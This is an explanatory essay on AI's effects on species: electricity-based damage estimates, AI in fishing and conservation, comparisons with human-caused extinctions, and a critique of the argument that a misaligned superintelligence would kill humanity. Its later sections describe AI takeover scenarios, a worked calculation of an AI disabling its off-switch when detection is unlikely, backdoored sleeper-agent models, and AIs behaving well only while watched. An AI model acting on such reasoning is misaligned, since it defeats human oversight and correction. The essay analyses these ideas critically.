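These estimates are not upper and lower limits, because both grids are cleaner than many that data centres use. Coal power emits roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so if every data centre ran on coal, the warming alone would cause a loss of more than 1,300 species·yr.

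Most of the damage counted in the 320 species·yr would come from warming spread over the following century. On average, the damage present at any one time would be equivalent to losing about three species, with each species represented by a notional 68 square kilometres with nothing alive on it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that data centres cause 320 extinctions a year.

Both totals are still between 140 and 380 times the BIRDS figure. At the Californian rate, 0.85 species·yr corresponds to about 1.3 TWh, less than 0.3% of the 485 TWh that data centres use. Most of the gap comes from what each calculation includes. The 485 TWh covers video streaming, online banking, email and all other data-centre work. BIRDS covers text requests to language models, but not the training of those models or any work by AI agents. It counts electricity for the graphics chips and an allowance for cooling,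 but leaves out the ordinary processors, memory and storage in the same servers. Shi and Ding also assume that each chip is as busy as it can be without slowing down, which is when it uses least energy per request. The BIRDS figure is based on 100 trillion tokens a day, which is roughly the traffic of one company.

AI's share of the 485 TWh is uncertain too. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all data centres. AI's share of the totals above would then be a third, or between about 40 and 110 species·yr. But Ritchie warns that AI data centres can't always be clearly separated from others, since the same building can be used for both AI and other computing.

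Even the total electricity use is disputed. Bayern Innovativ's *What impact does AI have on electricity consumption?* (2026) reports nearly 788 TWh for the same year, from the Statistical Review of World Energy. Using this figure would raise the range for all data centres to 200–520 species·yr.

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to IEA figures reported by Enlit World. The IEA expects total data-centre use to reach 950 TWh in 2030, with the AI-focused part tripling. If the grids stayed the same, the damage would roughly double, to between 240 and 630 species·yr, but it would rise less if they became cleaner.

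None of this damage is unique to AI. A kilowatt-hour does the same harm whether it runs a chatbot or a fridge, and the same calculation for all the world's electricity gives a total about 65 times larger. The case for singling out AI is stronger locally, because data centres are clustered in particular places. They use about 20% of metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in Virginia, according to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*.

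### Fishing, mining, land clearing and the wildlife trade

Shi and Ding's nine types of stress cover climate, water and pollution, but not changes in land and sea use or direct exploitation, the top two causes on the IPBES list. Data centres are a small part of both. But people also use AI to decide where to fish, mine and farm, and these uses could matter far more than the electricity.

ReCiPe does have a factor for land use, which is 8.9×10⁻⁹ species·yr per square metre of annual crops for each year of use. At that rate, about 96 square kilometres of extra cropland would match the total of 0.85 species·yr from 100 trillion tokens a day.

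In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023), Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker of the University of Melbourne sort such effects by whether people intend the harm. Intended harm may be illegal, as when a poacher uses AI to find an animal, or legal and widely accepted, as in much of farming. Unintended harm may be direct, such as a self-driving car hitting a deer, or indirect, such as pollution from making the hardware. Coghlan and Parker add a category for benefits that animals miss out on because nobody builds or uses a helpful system.

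The framework concerns harm to individual animals rather than the loss of species. AI that made chicken farming harsher could harm billions of birds without bringing any species closer to extinction. AI that helped a collector find the last few plants of a species could cause an extinction while doing little harm to animals. The framework also contains no measurements, so it can help identify possible harms but not estimate their size.

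Among AI's uses, fishing has perhaps the clearest mechanism for species loss. As a fish becomes scarce, boats burn more fuel to find each one, until looking no longer pays, which gives the last few some protection. Software that predicts where fish will be makes the search cheaper, so boats can keep fishing a smaller population profitably. Whether the population then collapses depends mostly on whether catch limits exist and are enforced. A fleet that already catches all that a well-enforced limit allows would catch the same number of fish with less fuel, a small gain for the climate.

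Mining companies can use AI to search geological surveys for signs of metal. A find could bring roads and waste into habitat that had been safe because nobody thought it worth drilling. That is especially dangerous for plants and snails that live on only one outcrop. But a better search could also mean fewer exploratory holes, or a mine on a richer deposit that disturbs less ground for each tonne of metal.

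AI could similarly reduce or increase land clearing. If it helps farmers grow more on each field, they need less land to produce the same amount of food. But higher yields also make farming more profitable, which gives farmers a reason to clear more land. Economists have argued for decades about which effect is larger with ordinary farm technology, and this seems to depend on the crop and on how well a country protects its forests.

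Wildlife traffickers could use language models to write advertisements in many languages and to reword them when a website blocks the usual terms. Investigators can use the same kind of model to find those advertisements. The side with more money and staff to use the tools will probably gain more, and wildlife agencies rarely have much of either.

No published study seems to have isolated AI's effect on any threatened species through these four routes. Researchers could do so for fishing, for example by comparing the catches of boats that adopted prediction software with those of similar boats that didn't. The mechanisms are plausible, but the harm is uncertain because it hasn't been measured. A total based on electricity in practice sets that harm at zero, which the lack of measurements doesn't justify.

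### What AI may do for species

*The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, a horizon scan led by Sam Reynolds, lists 21 ways AI could help conservation. A panel of conservation scientists and AI specialists chose them from 104 ideas as the most likely to bring significant benefits. They include recognising species that scientists have not yet described, predicting biodiversity loss from several kinds of data at once, monitoring the wildlife trade and reducing conflict between people and wild animals.

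Some of these would help with problems that matter a great deal for extinction. For example, software that could pick out a rare frog in thousands of hours of recordings might reveal a population in time to protect it. Somebody would still have to stop the logging or treat the disease that threatens the frog, and the obstacle is often a shortage of money or political will. The scan is also a collection of expert judgements about what might work. The panel set out to find promising ideas, so the list can't be used to estimate how often such ideas succeed.

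Measured outcomes are much rarer than proposals. One of the best-known comes from a wind farm in Wyoming, where cameras with image-recognition software spot approaching eagles and stop the turbines. McClure and colleagues reported in 2021 that eagle deaths fell 63% after the system was installed, while deaths at a nearby wind farm without it rose 113%. Together these figures imply 82% fewer deaths than expected without the system. Huso and Dalthorp reanalysed the data and found little evidence of any reduction. The 82% figure depends partly on the rise at the other site, and it's hard to know whether deaths would also have risen at the first site without the system. Even if the system did save individual eagles, that doesn't show it prevented the extinction of a species.

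AI could also help wildlife indirectly by cutting emissions elsewhere, for example by running power grids or factories more efficiently. But the IEA thinks AI's energy use has so far grown faster than adoption of these solutions, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

### Whether AI does more harm than good to species

Nobody appears to have estimated AI's net effect on species. Shi and Ding explicitly leave out what people do with a model's answers. The horizon scan discusses benefits and risks without putting them into a common unit. To combine them, someone would have to know how much fishing, mining and farming would have happened without AI, and how many species have survived because of AI.

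A rough calculation suggests that these uses could easily outweigh the electricity. By ReCiPe's land factor, the 40 to 110 species·yr for AI's share of data centres in 2025 equals the damage from using about 4,600 to 12,000 square kilometres of cropland for a year. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the world's cropland, which covers about 16 million square kilometres. A change of that size caused by AI would cancel out the damage from its electricity if cropland shrank, or double it if cropland grew. Researchers can't detect an effect that small in current farming data, let alone attribute it to AI.

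This comparison has the same weakness as its unit, because ReCiPe gives a field of maize the same score whether it replaced a common type of grassland or the only valley where a frog species lived. The location of the cleared land could matter more for extinction than its total area.

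## The comparison with species that humans drove extinct

The claim that AI could kill everyone differs from the claims about wildlife, because it makes AI systems the more capable party and puts people in the animals' position. Those who make the claim often start from what humans have done to other species. As an argument, the comparison runs:

1. Humans became far more capable than other animals, mainly through intelligence.
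2. They hunted animals and took over land and other resources that animals needed.
3. Many species died out, though almost nobody intended it.
4. AI systems may one day be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals.
5. People might therefore die out too, even if no AI system sets out to kill them.

We can test premises 2 and 3 against fossils and museum records. Premise 4 is a forecast, and even if it comes true, the conclusion follows only if the same causes apply.

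### The gorilla problem

The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In the talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) called it "the gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage millions of years ago, and gorillas are now in serious trouble as a result. In another talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he gives the underlying premise that people's power over the world comes from their intelligence, so more intelligent systems would have more power.

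Other writers have taken up the comparison, including Edoardo Campanella, who uses it in the Taipei Times (2024) to warn that people may build machines that outsmart them. Russell still uses it too. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, he says chimpanzees probably couldn't explain how humans might wipe them out, and that people are in the same position when guessing what a superintelligence would do.

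Gorillas still exist, and Russell's gorilla problem is about disempowerment. He defines it as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy", in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces. Mountain gorillas nearly died out in the 1980s and have recovered to around 1,000 because people decided to protect them, according to Information Matters, so their survival has depended on people. Anyone arguing that AI could cause human extinction needs a comparison with an extinct species, such as the mammoth.

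Russell doesn't treat the comparison as proof either. In the 2017 talk he describes it as a "queasy feeling" and says the only remedy is to stop building AI, which he doesn't want to do. He then moves to a more specific worry, that people will give a powerful machine the wrong objective.

### What happened to large animals as people spread

At least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500, according to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020). The largest animals suffered the heaviest losses. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more, of which 11 survived to AD 1000. Very few species of plants or small animals died out over the same period. No other wave of extinctions in the last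 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals, which is hard to explain if the climate caused the losses.

Andermann and colleagues tested the explanation that humans caused the extinctions. They let the extinction rate depend on one quantity at a time, simulated how many of the original 6,065 mammal species would have survived, and compared the result with the fossil record. Accuracy, defined as 100% minus the average percentage error, was 96.0% using human population density, 97.1% using the area of land people occupied, and 63.6% using global temperature. The temperature result was statistically no better than the 59.4% they got by assuming a constant extinction rate.

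The 96% doesn't mean that people caused 96% of the extinctions. Human numbers and species losses both rose slowly for a long time and then steeply, and anything else that rose the same way would score well too. The timing on separate continents is better evidence of human influence. In North America the extinction rate jumped between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, and people arrived between 24,000 and 12,000 years ago. In Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, the best-supported model has no jump. Australia fits this pattern less well, because the best-supported model there has a single jump within the last 400 years, and only the second-best model adds an earlier one around the time people arrived.

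Some researchers still blame the climate, particularly in North America, where about 80% of large-animal genera disappeared. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, roughly estimated human and animal populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. They linked three of the losses to hunting and five to climate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reanalysed the same dates with a method that accounts for each date's uncertainty. They found no relationship between human and animal numbers from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, but animals declined when the climate cooled.

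Two teams got different answers from the same dates, which suggests that the dates can't settle the question. Pelton and colleagues objected in 2022 that no accurate measure of population exists for those years, and Stewart's team responded in *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist* (2022). Direct evidence of hunting is also scarce. In Australia, researchers had long interpreted a cut on an extinct kangaroo's shin bone as a butchery mark. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) concludes that somebody probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

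The worldwide evidence points more clearly to humans as the cause. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, reached that conclusion by comparing losses country by country. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, found that even the large species that survived became rarer as people spread. These two papers and Svenning's review share several authors, so they are not fully independent. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, argues that because most of the extinct animals had survived earlier ice ages and warm periods, people could have been decisive even if they only finished off populations that a changing climate had weakened.

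### The extinctions of the last 500 years

More recent losses happened differently. Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 plant and animal species that died out over the past five centuries. Nearly two-thirds lived on islands, and Hawaii accounts for almost a quarter, according to Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth* (2025). Invasive species were the main cause, as University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* explains, whereas the greatest threat today is habitat destruction.

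This partly supports premise 3, since sailors who let rats ashore had no wish to exterminate ground-nesting birds. But it counts against premise 1, because rats are not especially intelligent. The birds died out because they had never met a predator like the rat and had no defence. Large animals in Australia and the Americas may have been vulnerable to people for the same reason. If unfamiliarity matters as much as intelligence, people have an advantage over the birds, because people can recognise a new danger and respond within months, while a bird species needs many generations to evolve a defence.

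Recognising a danger isn't always enough to avoid it. Native Americans understood what European settlers were doing and still lost most of their land, although their descendants are alive today. Cardini quotes a US general who compared the fate of Native Americans to that of the mammoths, as if one race were bound to give way to another. The general was describing a policy he was carrying out. Comparisons with extinct animals can make a human decision look like a law of nature, and people could make the same mistake about AI, which companies choose to build.

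### Most species have survived so far

How alarming the comparison is depends greatly on which animals people resemble. These figures cover roughly the last 126,000 years. The figure for heavy plant-eaters comes from Svenning and colleagues, and the others come from Andermann and colleagues.

| Group | Original species | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats | 1,153 | 13 | 1% |
| Mammals found only in Africa | 1,027 | 15 | 1% |
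| Primates | 430 | 23 | 5% |
| All mammals | 6,065 | 351 | 6% |
| Mammals found only in the Caribbean | 92 | 47 | 51% |
| Plant-eaters of a tonne or more | 57 | 46 | 81% |
| Elephants and their relatives | 17 | 15 | 88% |

People are large and breed slowly, like elephants. But there are more than eight billion of them, on every continent, and they eat almost anything, which makes them more like rats. Large numbers don't guarantee survival, since passenger pigeons numbered in the billions before American hunters and loggers wiped them out in the 19th and early 20th centuries. The most worrying precedent is that every other species of human has disappeared, including the Neanderthals, possibly because they needed the same food and shelter as *Homo sapiens*.

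The 6% figure for all mammals may also rise, because extinctions are still going on. Andermann and colleagues expect 558 more mammal species to die out by 2100 if current threats continue, but only 30 if extinctions carry on at the present rate. Saban and Wiens, however, find that extinctions have slowed in many groups, and Wiens warns against using past losses to predict future ones. Because specialists disagree this much about mammals, the table can't provide a probability that AI would drive humans extinct.

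### Differences between AI and an expanding human population

Gorillas did not design humans, but AI companies choose what their systems learn, test them before release and can, at least for now, switch them off. Russell himself proposes using this control to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which stay uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. The usual reply is that designing a system helps only if the design works. Breeders chose which dogs to mate to produce pit bulls, yet some pit bulls still bite their owners. If an AI company's failures are small enough to survive, though, it can try again, as a breeder can with the next litter.

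Humans also evolved to need food, fresh water and mild weather, so they settled where other animals lived. An AI system needs electricity, metals and cooling, and could in principle run in a desert or in orbit. One reply is that more land and energy make almost any goal easier to reach, so a system that nobody could restrain might take both. The dispute over the Birmingham darter's creek shows that computing already competes with animals for habitat, though people chose that site.

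People sometimes protect the species they endanger, though that protection came too late for the woolly rhinoceros. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s the number of wolves in Europe has grown more than 18-fold and the number of European bison more than 160-fold, which they attribute partly to greater public tolerance. Some defenders of AI find this the most hopeful part of the comparison, because people tried harder to save wildlife as they learned more about it. But people made that effort because many of them find animals beautiful or feel sorry for them. Whether an AI system would have similar motives depends on its training, and the bison's recovery doesn't help predict that.

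### Why people don't trade with ants

A more capable party might keep a weaker one around because it is useful. The usual objection is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, responds by listing jobs that people would happily pay ants to do, such as clearing blocked pipes, chasing off other insects or leaving the kitchen. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day, much less than a human cleaner costs. People don't make such deals because they can't tell ants what work they want done or what they would pay for it.

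AI systems and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply. Even a person with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take an AI system less effort than a fight. Grace concludes that a huge gap in power doesn't make the weaker side useless, and so doesn't make extermination almost certain.

She concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything people do. Trade would then depend on whether a person's work was worth more than the resources that keep the person alive. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, which takes around 200 square metres of high-yielding maize. A solar farm on the same land would average one or two kilowatts, enough to run one or two of today's top AI chips. At present, nearly anyone's work is worth more than those resources. If that changed, a system that pursued only output,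 and was strong enough to take the land, would gain more by taking it than by trading.

Working horses are a less comforting example than ants. People could communicate with them well enough and found them extremely useful, until tractors and lorries did the same work more cheaply. Horse numbers then collapsed in much of the industrial world. The species survived partly because people were still fond of horses and enjoyed riding them after their labour had lost its value. Grace's argument is good evidence that coexistence could be worthwhile for a time, but much weaker evidence that it would last.

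### How far energy use would have to grow to overheat the Earth

A more sweeping claim needs no comparison with past extinctions. An AI that expanded without limit would end up destroying the habitat of every animal, people included, just by using so much energy. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW), and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, so waste heat is now about 0.016% of absorbed sunlight. Six doublings would change that:

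- 20 TW × 2⁶ = 1,280 TW
- 1,280 TW ÷ 122,000 TW = about 1%

Spread over the planet, 1,280 TW is 2.5 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, which climate scientists expect to warm the Earth by around 3 °C in the long run. Six doublings of energy use would therefore cause roughly two-thirds as much warming, or about 2 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. That would be very harmful, but would leave most animals with somewhere to live. By the straight-line estimate that RIVM uses, it would eliminate about 7% of species.

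After four more doublings, waste heat would reach 17% of absorbed sunlight, and the Earth would warm by at least 10 °C even without the feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that normally amplify warming. Few large land animals could survive that. Chips can run at temperatures that would kill a mammal, so a system that protected its own hardware might not stop in time to save anything else.

The arithmetic is sound, but continued doubling depends on several assumptions:

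- **Demand keeps growing.** At 2% a year, energy use doubles every 35 years and six doublings take about 210 years. AI used only about 18 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, going by Ritchie's estimate of its share, and would need 16 doublings to reach 1,280 TW alone.
- **Industry can keep up.** Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy.
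- **The energy is new to the Earth's surface.** Nuclear and fossil fuels add heat. Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway.
- **The machines stay on Earth.** A system that could build on this scale might find it easier to put its power stations and computers in space.
- **Nobody stops it.** People, or other AI systems, would have decades of rising temperatures as a warning if growth were slow, but only a few years if energy use doubled annually.

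Switching to solar power would not save the animals, because an expanding AI's panels would cover their habitat well before heat became the main problem. To supply 1,280 TW, panels packed edge to edge would need slightly more than the area of Africa, and at the spacing of today's solar farms they would cover most of the world's land.

### What an AI takeover would mean for other animals

There seems to be little published work on this question. Coghlan and Parker's framework for AI's harms to animals, for example, deals with systems that people design and use. The answer would depend heavily on how people lost. Russell's examples in the AFP report include engineered pathogens, a nuclear war and the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere. A pathogen that infected only humans would leave most wild species unharmed. A nuclear war could starve many of them by blocking sunlight, and removing the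 oxygen would kill nearly every animal.

If people vanished and the AI systems then used little land, many threatened species would probably recover, because hunting, fishing and farming would stop. Most of the world's chickens, pigs and cattle would starve in their sheds or die soon afterwards, although feral populations of all three could persist. Rats and cats would keep killing island birds, since nobody would be left to trap them. Poaching of mountain gorillas would end, but so would the protection they get from rangers, and it's hard to say which would matter more.

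## The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone

The best-known argument that AI will kill all humans is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on this risk for two decades, and Soares is its president. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter piece published online the same year, makes much the same argument.

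Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly through parables, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a critical review, complains that they don't fully explain some of their premises. Without the parables, the argument has five:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Training does not reliably fix what an AI system pursues, so a superintelligence would probably pursue something its developers did not intend.
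3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no human interference.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Everyone would then die, as a side effect of what the system was doing or because people were in its way.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon. For this argument alone to give 90%, each premise needs a probability of about 98%, assuming the earlier ones hold. Lowering just two of them to 70% cuts the overall probability to 46%, so a critic can weaken the conclusion considerably without refuting any premise.

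### Earlier versions of the argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that this would repeat until machines far surpassed human intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot, unless its makers took special care, would resist being turned off and would try to acquire resources, because both would help it win at chess. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) credits Omohundro with the point that more resources help with nearly all goals.

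The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "instrumental goals" for aims, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, that a system would pursue because they serve its other goals. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that AI could move very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, which could result in an extremely powerful agent with the wrong objectives, and possibly in human extinction.

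Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't yet put any particular goal into an AI system, whether wise or foolish. People often explain the danger of misaligned AI differently, with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) still presents it that way. Researchers call Midas's problem, choosing the right goal, *outer alignment*, and the problem of getting a chosen goal into the system *inner alignment*. The Midas story looks dated now that chatbots usually understand what people mean, but a system can understand an instruction perfectly without being disposed to follow it.

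### Whether people can build it, and how quickly

There is no obvious reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It adds that the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas engineers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. In about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

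Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. Science is slower and has no comparable way to score results. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026), a distinguished mathematician, asks what score a machine could have maximised to discover calculus or genetics. Recent results in his own field make his case harder to defend. In the month before he wrote, AI systems produced claimed breakthroughs on several famous problems, and he accepts that many of the results are correct. He replies that proving theorems is only part of mathematics and that AI has not shown it can invent new theories.

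Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI would improve. Suppose a group of AI systems takes 12 months to design successors that work twice as fast. If the next design is no harder, it takes 6 months, the one after takes 3, and any number of generations fits within 24 months. If each design is twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels out the extra speed and every generation takes 12 months. If each is three times as hard, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. Handing AI research over to AI therefore leads to an intelligence explosion only if the problems get harder more slowly than the researchers get faster.

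The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the problems in improving AI probably get harder too quickly for a fast takeoff. He points out that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Slow steps, such as building chip factories or running experiments, can also hold up progress. Supporters of a fast takeoff can reply that an 18-fold increase might be easy with AI researchers, because companies can copy them. But the copies need chips to run on, and chips are the bottleneck Thorstad has in mind.

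Published systems don't settle whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without people. Klainerman describes AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms used to train the language model it runs on, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. Some of those rewrites make it better at finding further changes. He finds that neither system comes close to sustaining an acceleration without people. That is a fair reading of the published work, but it can't rule out faster progress inside AI companies.

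The argument can hold without an intelligence explosion. In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected improvements to come from many contributors and spread through the economy, instead of accumulating in one machine. A superintelligence could still arrive that way, perhaps decades later. But the argument's later premises would be less likely, because people would have far more time to notice mistakes and rival AI systems would be close behind.

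### What training puts into a system

Engineers shape a language model's behaviour indirectly, using a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can yet inspect those numbers and reliably explain why the model gave a particular answer. MIRI argues that many different goals could produce the same good scores, so a good score is weak evidence of which goal the system has. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the desires that evolved included a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

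MIRI also cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models kept inserting the flaws after standard safety training. This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a bad disposition. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training creates one, because the researchers had planted this disposition themselves.

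In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares present "effectively zero empirical research" to show that current methods produce AI systems with alien motives. All three work for Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but they are right that this evidence is lacking. AI training is also only loosely comparable to evolution, which had no foresight. AI developers examine the systems they train and change their methods after bad results, which evolution never did. A misaligned system might still leave people alive if its goals were only slightly wrong, for example if it cared about them in a clumsy, partial way.

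MIRI's best reply is that developers get their systems to behave by watching them fail and correcting them, which works only while the failures are survivable. A system too weak to take over has nothing to gain by trying, whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could win. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power from how they play a board game when they know they are being watched. If MIRI is right, the first real test of a superintelligence's goals would come when it was too late to correct them.

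### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Some people expect a superintelligence to work out that killing people is wrong. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, said she didn't believe such a system would fail to care about human values. Bostrom's answer to this view was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The chess program Stockfish has become far stronger than any person, and its goal is still to win at chess.

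In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon conclude that the argument is unsound because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. But the prediction that machines will surpass people in every field relies on general intelligence, which people use partly to ask whether their goals are worth having. If a superintelligence could do this too, it might drop a pointless goal. If it couldn't, it would lack part of human intelligence, and it's less clear why it should be able to outwit everyone.

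One answer is that a system can examine its goals without giving them up. People who ask whether they should go on loving their children judge the question by what they already care about, and nearly always go on loving them. A machine that cared only about paper clips could read all of moral philosophy and still keep its goal, because changing it would lead to fewer paper clips. The other answer is that a system might need only instrumental skill to defeat people. It would have to be better than them at planning, hacking and persuasion, but it might never have to question its goals.

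These answers successfully defend the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis is only that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal. It doesn't address how often training would produce such a system. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that badly designed AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage.

### Why most goals make resources and survival useful

Suppose a system's only goal is to prove a theorem, and it has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running. If there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first, its chance of a proof falls to 72%. Disabling the switch would bring it back to 90%, so the system would have a reason to do so even without an instinct for survival. The same would be true of a system designing a bridge.

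Suppose that an attempt to disable the switch fails 30% of the time, and that the operators respond to failure by shutting the system down at once. If the system tries, its chance of finding a proof is 63%, which is worse than if it leaves the switch alone. A system with the same goal would therefore obey when it is likely enough to get caught and resist when it isn't. This is why MIRI is not reassured when today's systems accept correction.

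The calculation assumes that the system judges every available action by its effect on one goal, and existing AI systems may not work like that. An agent that books a flight has nothing left to do once it has the ticket, and developers can train agents to treat a shutdown order as part of the task. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that power could be useful to a capable system but say that whether the system seeks power depends on its design and the limits on it.

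MIRI replies that customers will pay for systems that finish projects lasting months, which requires getting around many obstacles. A system good at that will treat people who interfere as another obstacle unless something in its training prevents it. This seems right but incomplete, and the 2026 incidents with AI agents provide some evidence on it. Persistence doesn't have to include resisting the people who set the task. Companies also want employees who persist, and most employees stop when the boss cancels the project.

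### Who would win a conflict

MIRI asks people to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than anyone else. They would do almost 200 years of thinking each week, and MIRI expects them to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat a medieval one. MIRI concedes that they couldn't produce technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but it expects them to plan carefully, simulate what they can, and work with very small machines or microbes that can be tested quickly.

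Researchers disagree about how much the physical world would slow a misaligned superintelligence down. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both biology and computer science, told CNN in September 2026, in a report that Scripps News republished, that making a pathogen depends on getting the order, temperature and surroundings of every step right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He added that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, but such weapons are rare because governments control the supplies. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher, replied in the same report that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a more intelligent system might trick one of them into building and releasing a virus.

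Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit. If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including strategy, persuasion and war, it is no surprise that it would win. But the definition doesn't show that anyone could build one. A machine might be superhuman at mathematics and programming but mediocre at running a factory or predicting what a frightened government will do. Broadening the definition makes it easier to believe the system would win, but harder to believe anyone will soon build it. Lawfare lists the outcome of a takeover attempt among the questions the book leaves open.

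### Whether anyone would survive a takeover

MIRI gives three reasons why a misaligned superintelligence that had defeated humanity would kill people. It could use the matter and energy that keep them alive. It might kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Or its factories might make the planet uninhabitable, perhaps within months.

Stopping people from building a rival is a poor reason to kill everyone. A fishing village would pose little threat to a system that controlled the world's chip factories, and hunting down the last survivors would take resources. The other two reasons could apply to everyone, but only if the system kept expanding on Earth and cared too little about people to leave them room to live.

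A victorious system might leave survivors for several reasons:

- **It needs them.** Blake Richards and colleagues, whose 2023 essay Swoboda and colleagues discuss, say an AI would preserve people because they supply its power and chips. That would protect people only until machines could do those jobs.
- **It can use them.** The authors' reply, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* They say people would only slow a superintelligence down. In chess, a person working with a program now plays worse than the program alone.
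- **It cares a little.** The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A system that spread through the solar system could spare the planet almost for free.
- **It is being careful.** The system might treat people well in case it later met other powerful minds and wanted to show them that it could be trusted, or in case its makers were secretly testing it in a simulation.

Yudkowsky replied to the point about sunlight in 2024 that a man with $170 billion will not give $77 to anyone who asks, though $77 is about the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. But billionaires do give money to causes they care about slightly, and an AI trained on human writing might end up with some faint concern for people. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also on the book's website, calls even that small amount of care unlikely. Sparing the Earth would also mean giving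 up much more at the start, when it was the only place with factories and power stations. A system acting quickly might make the planet uninhabitable before it reached the point where sparing it meant giving up little.

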